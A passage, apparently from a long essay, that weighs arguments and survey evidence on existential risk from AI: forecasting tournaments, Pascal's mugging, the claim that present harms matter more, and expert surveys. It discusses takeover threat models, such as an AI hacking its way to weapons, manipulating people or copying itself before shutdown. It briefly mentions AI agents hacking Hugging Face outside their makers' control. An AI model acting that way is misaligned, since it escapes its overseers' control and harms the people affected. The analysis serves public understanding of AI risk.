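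The discussion changed few minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others. In the published account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if the participants were sifting evidence methodically, since four months of shared arguments should have brought their views closer. They suggest it is less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, on questions where nobody could embarrass them for decades. Sceptics can fairly cite two other findings from the paper. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's forecasts were.

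In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly, 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned". After eight weeks the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The two groups did understand each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

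The sceptics and the concerned group agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Forecasting Research Institute researchers report that both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of at least one severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. So the sceptics' 0.12% estimate mostly reflects how slowly they expected the world to change, and doesn't mean they expected AI to be safe.

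The definition also lowered the figure. To count as an existential catastrophe, an event had to wipe out humanity or cause a collapse lasting at least a million years. If AI took permanent control of the world but left billions of people alive in reasonable comfort, the forecasters would not have counted it. So neither 0.12% nor the tournament's 0.38% is an estimate of AI risk as section 1 defined it. An estimate that included loss of control would have to be at least as high, and would probably be much higher.

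Many of the sceptics gave reasons for their low estimates but did not find them reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. The superforecasters in the tournament took a similar view. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the various dangers, they, like the experts, gave AI the largest share.

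It is harder to say which group's numbers deserve more trust. The experts were not a neutral sample, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters have forecast AI progress less accurately so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely.

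This matters because the low estimates depended partly on the assumption that AI would arrive late. When asked to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%. Still, accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, though both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views of the long-term risks.

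Figures as low as 0.38% may also be less reliable than they look. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when respondents were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they were asked for percentages. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement, thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who had firmer views or more practice with probability. But he added that researchers had studied forecasts of low probabilities very little. Most people have no intuitive sense of the difference between one chance in 300 and one in 30,000, although under the decision rule the first justifies spending 100 times as much as the second.

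### Pascal's mugging

The decision rule gives implausible results when probabilities are tiny. Suppose a stranger says he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people unless you hand over your wallet. You are sure he is lying, but you can't put the chance that he is telling the truth at exactly zero. If you say it is one in a trillion trillion, he can raise the number of victims until the expected loss exceeds what is in your wallet. You should then pay, according to the rule. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most people conclude from it that tiny chances of vast losses should not govern what we do.

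The first reader to comment on Scott Alexander's 2015 post on Slate Star Codex objected that AI risk "seems rather like Pascal's Mugger". Another reader replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the term, was among the people most concerned about AI, and that this was consistent because the probability isn't tiny. Some people who worry about AI do leave themselves open to the objection. Bengio writes that we should take "even a small probability" of catastrophe seriously because its impact could be so large. He sets no lower limit on "small", so the same reasoning would apply to a probability as tiny as the mugger's. But Bengio doesn't need an argument that covers tiny probabilities, because he said in 2023 that he saw a 20% probability of catastrophe, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

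The mugger's threat works only because he can increase the number of victims without limit. If the loss is eight billion lives, a one-in-ten-billion chance means less than one expected death, and the rule would justify only a modest precaution. The problem returns if somebody counts all the people who might ever live, perhaps trillions of trillions, and argues that even a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving them outweighs every other use of money. The objection is a good answer to that argument, but it doesn't apply to the sums in the table, which count only people now alive.

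There is no agreed probability below which it is reasonable to ignore a danger. People wear seat belts on short car journeys, even though any given passenger's chance of being killed is less than one in a million, because putting on a seat belt takes almost no effort. The threshold for ignoring a danger must therefore lie well below one in a million, at least when precautions take little effort. The sceptics' 0.12% is about 1,200 times higher than one in a million, so they can't dismiss it as a case of Pascal's mugging.

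A subtler form of the objection is that one person can make very little difference. A single donor or researcher might reduce a 5% risk by only one part in a billion. But a single voter, or an inspector who checks one bolt on one aircraft, also has only a tiny chance of making a difference. Each of them contributes to a joint effort whose total effect is large enough to matter, and we don't usually dismiss the inspector's work as a case of Pascal's mugging.

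A sceptic can also call the probability invented rather than tiny. *The basic argument for AI safety* claims that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter replied that superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades, so each should start with a very small probability. The commenter is right that uncertainty alone doesn't justify the 1% figure. But the present decade wasn't picked at random, and people can adjust the probability based on what AI systems now do.

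One of Nielsen's readers worried that his method would assign a significant probability to any fantasy that nobody had disproved, such as teacups in the sky. Nielsen answered with Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot in orbit, which he placed around Saturn. He thought its probability was lower than the chance of winning a lottery, because very few spacecraft have gone to Saturn and engineers control a spacecraft's weight so closely that they would have noticed a teapot on board. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million needs evidence about AI as strong as Nielsen's evidence against the teapot.

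## "The real dangers are elsewhere": dismissal by priority

A researcher can also avoid estimating the chance of catastrophe by saying that other dangers matter more. Someone who says "the real dangers are elsewhere" agrees that people should worry about AI, but about misuse, bias, lost jobs, misinformation or the power of a few companies. The subtitle of Gary Marcus's 2026 essay partly did this. The wording is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews from 2022, experts worried that stories about superintelligence, "while important, may distract from the pressing issues of the day".

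People who talk this way usually make at least one of three claims:

- Present harms are worse than the risk of extinction, or more urgent.
- Attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms.
- Talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The claims about attention and about companies are not evidence about how large AI risk is, since both could be true whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.01% or 30%.

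### The case in 2023

The best-known versions of this dismissal were responses to the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They granted that recent progress had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would wipe out humanity. But they thought a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that most signatories expected runaway AI only after a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They also argued that AI was already doing harm that people could reduce now, and that a "rogue human" using AI could probably do the same damage as a rogue AI much sooner.

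They still wanted institutions that would reduce present risks and leave society better placed to handle new ones. But they argued that anyone who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should be demanding a shutdown, and that otherwise more urgent risks should come first. This overlooks the possibility of a danger that is ten years away but takes fifteen years to prepare for.

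Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the longer case that July in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and the other three were academics in Montreal. The four wrote that extinction through a rogue superintelligence "is not an impossibility" but is extremely unlikely. They argued that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. It can't hunt people unless somebody gives it weapons, and people control how much it affects the climate. Before an AI could do without people, somebody would have to automate mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would be a "checkpoint" where people could see the danger and intervene.

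The rest of the essay is about scarcity. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and money goes to whatever society calls a priority. The essay objects only to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, not to continuing research on it.

This is better than most hedged dismissals by the tests in section 1. The authors gave no number, but they gave grounds and named developments that would make them take the risk more seriously. But their argument is mainly about extinction and does much less to rule out a permanent loss of control. They wrote that a superintelligence would want to preserve people, who are as basic to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours. People decide where plants may grow even while preserving them, so a superintelligence could preserve people and still control them.

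They also pointed out that society spends little on deflecting asteroids, because a strike is improbable. That policy is sensible. People can be confident in it because astronomers spent decades searching for the large asteroids and working out their orbits, whereas nobody has done a comparable survey for AI.

### Where these authors stand now

The authors have since moved in different directions. Lazar founded the MINT Lab, which studies the philosophy of computing and AI safety. Undated slides from the lab include the line "AGI might kill us all" and a warning not to play this down because it sounds like science fiction. The slides describe prevention as "totally feasible; likely to be stuffed up".

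Narayanan is calmer about catastrophic risks. In slides for a World Bank conference, based on his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he summed up the world's preparedness for them as "We have work to do but we're on track" and recommended more resilience.

Agüera y Arcas still makes the priority claim in nearly its original form. Crockett (2025) interviewed him for *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* about his new book, which argues that AI is real intelligence. He said progress seemed to be "on a rocket", and that he worried about politics, the economy and social media. But he thought that fear of "runaway malign AI" reflects our psychology more than true dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change. He reasoned that Nick Bostrom had imagined an alien game-player, whereas developers trained today's general systems on human language, which makes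 them "very human, for good and for ill". This is only partly reassuring, since humans have often seized power and refused to give it back.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow like a city, through billions of people and AI agents working together. They object that fear of a single godlike machine leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". That phrase passes none of the tests, because someone who thought the technology had an even chance of existing could say the same.

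### Which danger is worse?

The best argument for putting present harms first is that they are certain. Governments already use facial recognition to track people, for example. But a certain harm can still be smaller than an uncertain one, and comparing them requires the same calculation as in section 5.

Suppose a foundation can spend $10 million either on fixing faulty medical software, which would prevent 20 deaths, or on safety research that would remove one millionth of the risk of extinction. The research would prevent about 8 expected deaths if that risk is 0.1% and about 400 if it is 5%, so the foundation should fix the software in the first case and fund the research in the second. A director who picks the software because she puts the risk at 0.1%, or because she doubts that the research would achieve anything, has made a reasoned choice. But she hasn't compared the options if she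 says only that medical errors are real and extinction is speculative.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes two camps in this dispute, one concerned with social harms and the other with uncontrollable AI. It identifies their main difference as how likely they think AI is to escape control, and attributes their quarrel over resources largely to that. If so, arguing about priorities without discussing the probability is unlikely to settle the quarrel. For the same reason, the finding that only 3% of researchers name existential risk as their main worry (see section 7) doesn't show how large they think the risk is.

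In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price responded to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By his rough count, commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he thought an acceptable risk to the whole species should be lower still. Price's rule helps decide whether to take a risk seriously, but not whether to rank it first. AI risk could easily meet his threshold and still be a lower priority than malaria for the next million dollars.

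Some people make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That argument also needs a probability of extinction, because without one it would make asteroids an overriding priority too.

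The dangers are also getting harder to sort into present and speculative ones. Forlini notes that a human who hacked Hugging Face the way OpenAI's agents did in 2026 would be committing a crime. A system acting outside its makers' control is therefore a present harm, though so far on a small scale.

### Does worry about extinction crowd out other worries?

The *Noema* essay argues that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Scarce attention alone can't support this asymmetry. If attention is finite, an hour that a legislator spends on deepfakes is an hour not spent on superintelligence. The asymmetry would hold only if work on present harms also reduced the larger risk, and some of it doesn't. For example, removing racial bias from a hiring program doesn't reveal whether a more capable system has goals of its own.

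Researchers can test whether people's concern really shifts. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style was the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

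The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 in the June one. The table shows what happened to people's ratings of *immediate* harms after they read about existential ones.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
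| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the crowding-out claim. It fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Of the increases, only the one of 0.18 remained significant after the same correction. Working back from the published figures, the true effect on impact in June was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, so any distraction was slight. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

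This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about laws and money, which the *Noema* piece was concerned with. The participants were members of the public who gave their opinions after reading a few headlines once. They could raise their ratings of both dangers together, but a funder can't spend the same grant twice. A legislature might also respond to several years of lobbying in ways that a reader of five headlines would not.

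Swoboda and colleagues looked more directly at laws and money. They reconstructed the distraction argument with two premises, that talk of extinction has four effects and that these effects distract from present harms.

| Claimed effect of talk about extinction | What Swoboda and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear |
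| Technology executives dominate policy debates and press for self-regulation | Executives are prominent, but executives have long been prominent in other industries, such as tobacco, where they played risks down |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence; Google's chief executive, for instance, called his own system's biased images "unacceptable" |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

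They also doubted the other premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum and rules that address present harms may also reduce future ones. They allowed for some trade-offs but judged the argument "largely unsupported".

That verdict is fair as far as it goes. It shows that critics haven't proved their case, which is weaker than showing that the case is false. A few bills on deepfakes can't tell us how many more there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk. (One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.)

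CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds chairs for two of the four *Noema* authors, is a small example of a funder paying for both. It runs a research programme under the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Projects in its *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) include a system for detecting disinformation campaigns and safeguards for vulnerable users of companion chatbots. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) then announced money for four projects in an international programme on alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals. Five weeks later, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) announced a similar sum for eight projects in the social sciences and humanities. Worry about extinction may have helped create a budget that now pays for work on chatbots, but one programme isn't enough evidence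 to establish that.

Shifts in public debate offer another rough check on whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms. If it did, those harms should have gained attention as such talk faded. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), people had largely stopped discussing extinction by March 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expresses the belief that "AI opportunity, not AI risk" was driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. This is his impression, not a measurement, but if he is right, enthusiasm about AI was displacing concern about both extinction and present harms.

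Concern about one AI risk may even increase concern about others. When Jacob Coxon's warning spread in September 2026, Forlini suggested that growing concern about data centres and jobs had made the public more receptive to it. People who campaign about extinction also have a practical reason to discuss more immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

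### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Talk of AI risk probably does benefit AI companies in some ways. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* lists three: it can shape regulation in the companies' favour, help them recruit, and attract investors by implying that their products will be enormously powerful. Lazar and colleagues feared that rules against rogue AI would entrench the firms that proposed them. They warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

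Warning about AI risk can also hurt the companies. Swoboda and colleagues point out that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to demand more regulation. Company leaders also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the request for tools to slow AI development described in section 3. According to Clark, they included Anthropic's chief executive, as well as chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Requesting tools that could halt a company's main product is an odd way to advertise it, though a cynic could answer that a slowdown suits whichever company is ahead.

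The benefit AI companies get from talking about superintelligence doesn't prove that they do it for that reason. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, believes that the companies are sincere and that their "ideological commitments" make them reckless. In his view, the talk is worse than marketing, because a company can drop a marketing line when it stops working.

The danger could be real even if the motive were purely commercial, just as fires are real even though fire-alarm salesmen profit from talk of them. The same suspicion would count against sceptics, since a company that wants to avoid strict rules gains when people hear that the risk is remote. Nick Clegg, who complained of speculative predictions about AI, was Meta's president of global affairs, and Agüera y Arcas helped write the *Noema* essay as a Google executive.

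The argument from corporate interest is more useful for judging a particular law. If a company proposes requiring a licence for every developer of advanced AI, it makes sense to ask whether smaller rivals could afford one.

### Human frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues examined two other arguments that often accompany the priority claim. Both suggest that ordinary good management will take care of extinction too. The argument from human frailty, which appeared briefly in section 1, runs as follows:

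1. AI can threaten human existence only through human failings, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice.
2. If so, reducing those failings would reduce the risk.
3. So we can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
4. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
5. If we can reduce the risk this way, and have reasons to do so anyway, there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover.

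Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people were more careful. They doubt the first premise because separate groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. The fifth premise is weaker still, since people can work on both. They add that the failings may be impossible to fix. Leading experts disagree so widely about AI risk that at least one side must be badly wrong, which gives little reason to rely on good judgement.

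In its checkpoints argument, the *Noema* article claims that there will be time to act because a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after several distinct steps, such as building it, automating the economy and giving it access to weapons, and people can intervene at each. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made the point more bluntly in 2016, when he asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off.

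Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could hack its way to weapons, manipulate people and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply assumes that intelligence readily turns into power, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute, so it won't persuade someone who shares their view. The objection to the earliest checkpoint, deciding not to build a superintelligence, doesn't depend on that assumption. That checkpoint works only if people recognise the danger in advance and then agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

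The *Noema* authors could fairly reply that checkpoints need guarding and that they want people to do it. But then somebody has to decide what would count as a warning and who has the authority to stop a company that ignores one. Making those decisions is already work on AI risk, and it has to begin before the first checkpoint.

### Work that serves both

Some measures reduce both present harms and extreme risks. Writing in TIME, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan proposed independent audits of AI companies, safety standards and human oversight of critical decisions. Auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and they could also look for systems that subvert human control. The *Noema* essay favoured research on detecting manipulation by AI, which would be useful whether the target is a pensioner or an engineer guarding a data centre. Evans and colleagues want some AI systems to audit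 others. For example, a labour department's system might check a company's hiring algorithm. Their principle that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself would also apply to the single powerful machine that they doubt will exist.

The overlap is only partial. Limits on publishing powerful models might keep them from people who would misuse them or let them run out of control. The *Noema* essay objected that the same limits could make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. A government deciding on such a rule can't fully satisfy both concerns, and the right choice depends partly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

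## How many researchers hold hedged views, and whether concern has grown

Nobody has counted how many AI researchers hold views that amount to a hedged dismissal. A hedged dismissal has three parts, but survey organisers ask people to rate single statements or to put a probability on a bad outcome, so any estimate has to combine answers to separate questions.

### Concerned about a risk they call overstated

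For a small survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Field does not say when the survey ran, but one of the texts that respondents read was published in June 2024, so the answers date from that month or later.

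Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale running from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Field had drawn the statements from the main objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews. AGI here meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Six of the statements bear on hedged dismissals:

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
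|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

The 77% and the 43% add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate those risks. If the two answers were independent, the overlap would be about 33%. The actual overlap is probably smaller, because Field found that the two answers belong to opposing clusters of belief. The same calculation for the statement that AGI is too far away gives an overlap of at least 19%. With only 111 respondents, each percentage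 could easily be off by eight or nine points.

Holding both views is not always a hedged dismissal. "Overstated" doesn't specify by whom or by how much, so a researcher who puts the risk at 5% and has read an article implying 50% could agree with both statements and still want a good deal done about the risk. The people who thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about came closer to a hedged dismissal, since "not worth worrying about" is a practical conclusion. Even their position may have been consistent, if they were concerned about catastrophes that people could cause with weaker AI. The low support for the last statement in the table suggests that few respondents thought safety work was a waste of time.

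People who thought the risks overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that somebody can always switch them off. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view and contrasts it with "AI as uncontrollable agent". So these people often had a reason for minimising the risks, and the question to argue about is whether AI will stay a tool. If it will, the core worry in section 1 does not arise, and a researcher who believes this can consistently be concerned about catastrophic misuse while thinking talk of takeover exaggerated.

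### Does scepticism come from not having read the arguments?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms, including "instrumental convergence". This term refers to the step in section 1's core worry where systems with very different goals all have reason to stay switched on.

The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share of people who had heard of the term. That is the share who knew the idea reasonably well. The question had five possible answers, and a later table shows that 63% chose one of the bottom two ("never heard of it" and "heard of it"). The other 37% knew more than the name. They consisted of the 16% who knew a little and the 21% who chose one of the top two answers ("know a fair amount" and "know it well").

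People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. A more striking contrast concerned "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But only 23% of respondents knew it that well, which is about 25 people, so the 15% is about four of them. Some of the 25 were probably professional safety researchers, few of whom would be in that job if they thought an off switch was enough. (The averages that Field prints for safety researchers are all whole numbers of sevenths, so there seem to have been just seven of them.)

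Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That may be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could suggest that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work. The correlations support both explanations about equally well.

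Field tested the idea more directly in the same survey by randomly assigning respondents one of four short texts. Three contained warnings from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Russell's text was the best received, though the four texts did not differ clearly in their effects.

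Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust, but the evidence is weak. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also can't show what longer study would do, since few people on either side change their view of their own field after five minutes of reading.

### The 5% median

AI Impacts has run much larger surveys of people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the two later rounds. The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August and drew 738 replies from authors at two conferences, a response rate of 17%. The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October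 and drew 2,778 replies from authors at five conferences and one journal, a response rate of 15%.

In the main question about risk, respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%, because a minority gave much higher figures. About 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%.

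In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views. A researcher in that position could honestly tell a journalist that she is optimistic about AI, or that it might kill everyone. If she says both, whether that is a hedged dismissal depends on what she thinks people should do.

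Their other answers suggest which part of the worry they doubted. The preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven traits that some of the best AI systems might have by 2043. Most respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals (82%) and would often surprise people (69%). Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median below an even chance. Many researchers therefore seem to have accepted that AI will do things nobody intended, but to have been less sure that it will try to gain power over people.

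AI Impacts also summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI will carry out people's instructions to the letter even when the result isn't what they wanted. This is one way to state the alignment problem. In 2016, 63% of respondents rated work on it as less valuable than other work in the field. By 2023, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents still didn't generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

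That combination resembles a hedged dismissal, with "important" as the concession and "not especially valuable today" as the practical conclusion. It can also be a considered judgement. Someone might think the problem is too hard to make progress on yet, as Andrew Ng did. The question also compares alignment with the rest of AI research, so someone might give this answer without dismissing alignment if they rated it equal to, say, research on medical AI that will save lives next year.

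### How much the wording matters

Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions. Unlike the general question, these were specifically about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to the definition of AI risk in section 1. The table shows the 2023 answers.

| What respondents put a probability on | Number answering | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
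|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing this | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing this within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The first two rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the gap between the means is larger than chance would easily produce, and the same thing happened in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. A difference of a few percentage points between two surveys therefore means little unless both used the same wording.

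Thomas Dietterich, who had joined Horvitz in calling for research on the risk, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions took the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. He also objected that some told respondents to assume that somebody will build machines that outperform people at everything. Not every researcher accepts that assumption. Someone who thinks such machines have a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do, puts the overall risk from them at 1%, but she would count towards the survey's 5%.

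If this assumption had inflated the figures, people should have given lower ones in answer to the direct questions, which don't contain it. Their median answers were the same or higher. This isn't conclusive, because the same people also answered the general question and may have kept its assumption in mind. It also doesn't answer Dietterich's broader complaint that asking several questions about extinction encourages people to take it seriously. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, defended its purpose to the magazine, saying that people want to know what AI researchers think about these things. The published paper warns that the forecasts aren't a reliable guide to the truth.

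Yes-or-no questions have the opposite drawback. Grace and Sandkühler's paper cites a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, with 327 respondents from a target population of 6,323. 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% might give either answer, depending on how she interprets "plausible". So the split doesn't show how many researchers see no real risk or how many expect a disaster.

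### Who replied

Grace (2024) summarised the survey results online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and one reader doubted their value because 85% of the people contacted had not taken part. The reader argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

The possible error is large. If the researchers who did not respond were half as likely as those who did to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone contacted would be about 22%, instead of 38%. If none of them would have given such a figure, the share would be about 6%.

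To limit this bias, AI Impacts described the subject only vaguely in its invitations, so people had little information about the topic when deciding whether to reply. It also offered $50, which attracts people without strong feelings about extinction. Most demographic groups responded at similar rates, and only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample was not full of campaigners. These are good reasons to think the bias is modest, though nobody can check the opinions of people who never answered.

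Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, which fits Field's result and has the same two explanations. Seniority made little difference, so the figures aren't mainly due to students being more easily alarmed.

### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

A larger survey by University College London seems to point the other way. O'Donovan and colleagues published it in March 2026 but collected responses from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint server since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share of invitees who started the survey.

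O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. The largest was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. They call this a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and think it indicates that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

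The finding is compatible with a median of 5%, because the two surveys measured different things. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance that faked videos will distort elections at 90%. Asked what worries her most, she may well name the videos. If every respondent had given extinction a 5% chance and ranked it as their second-biggest worry, the UCL survey's figure would have been zero.

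In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. It ranked above scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. The same sample produced the 5% median, so campaigners are wrong to cite that figure as proof that extinction is researchers' chief fear.

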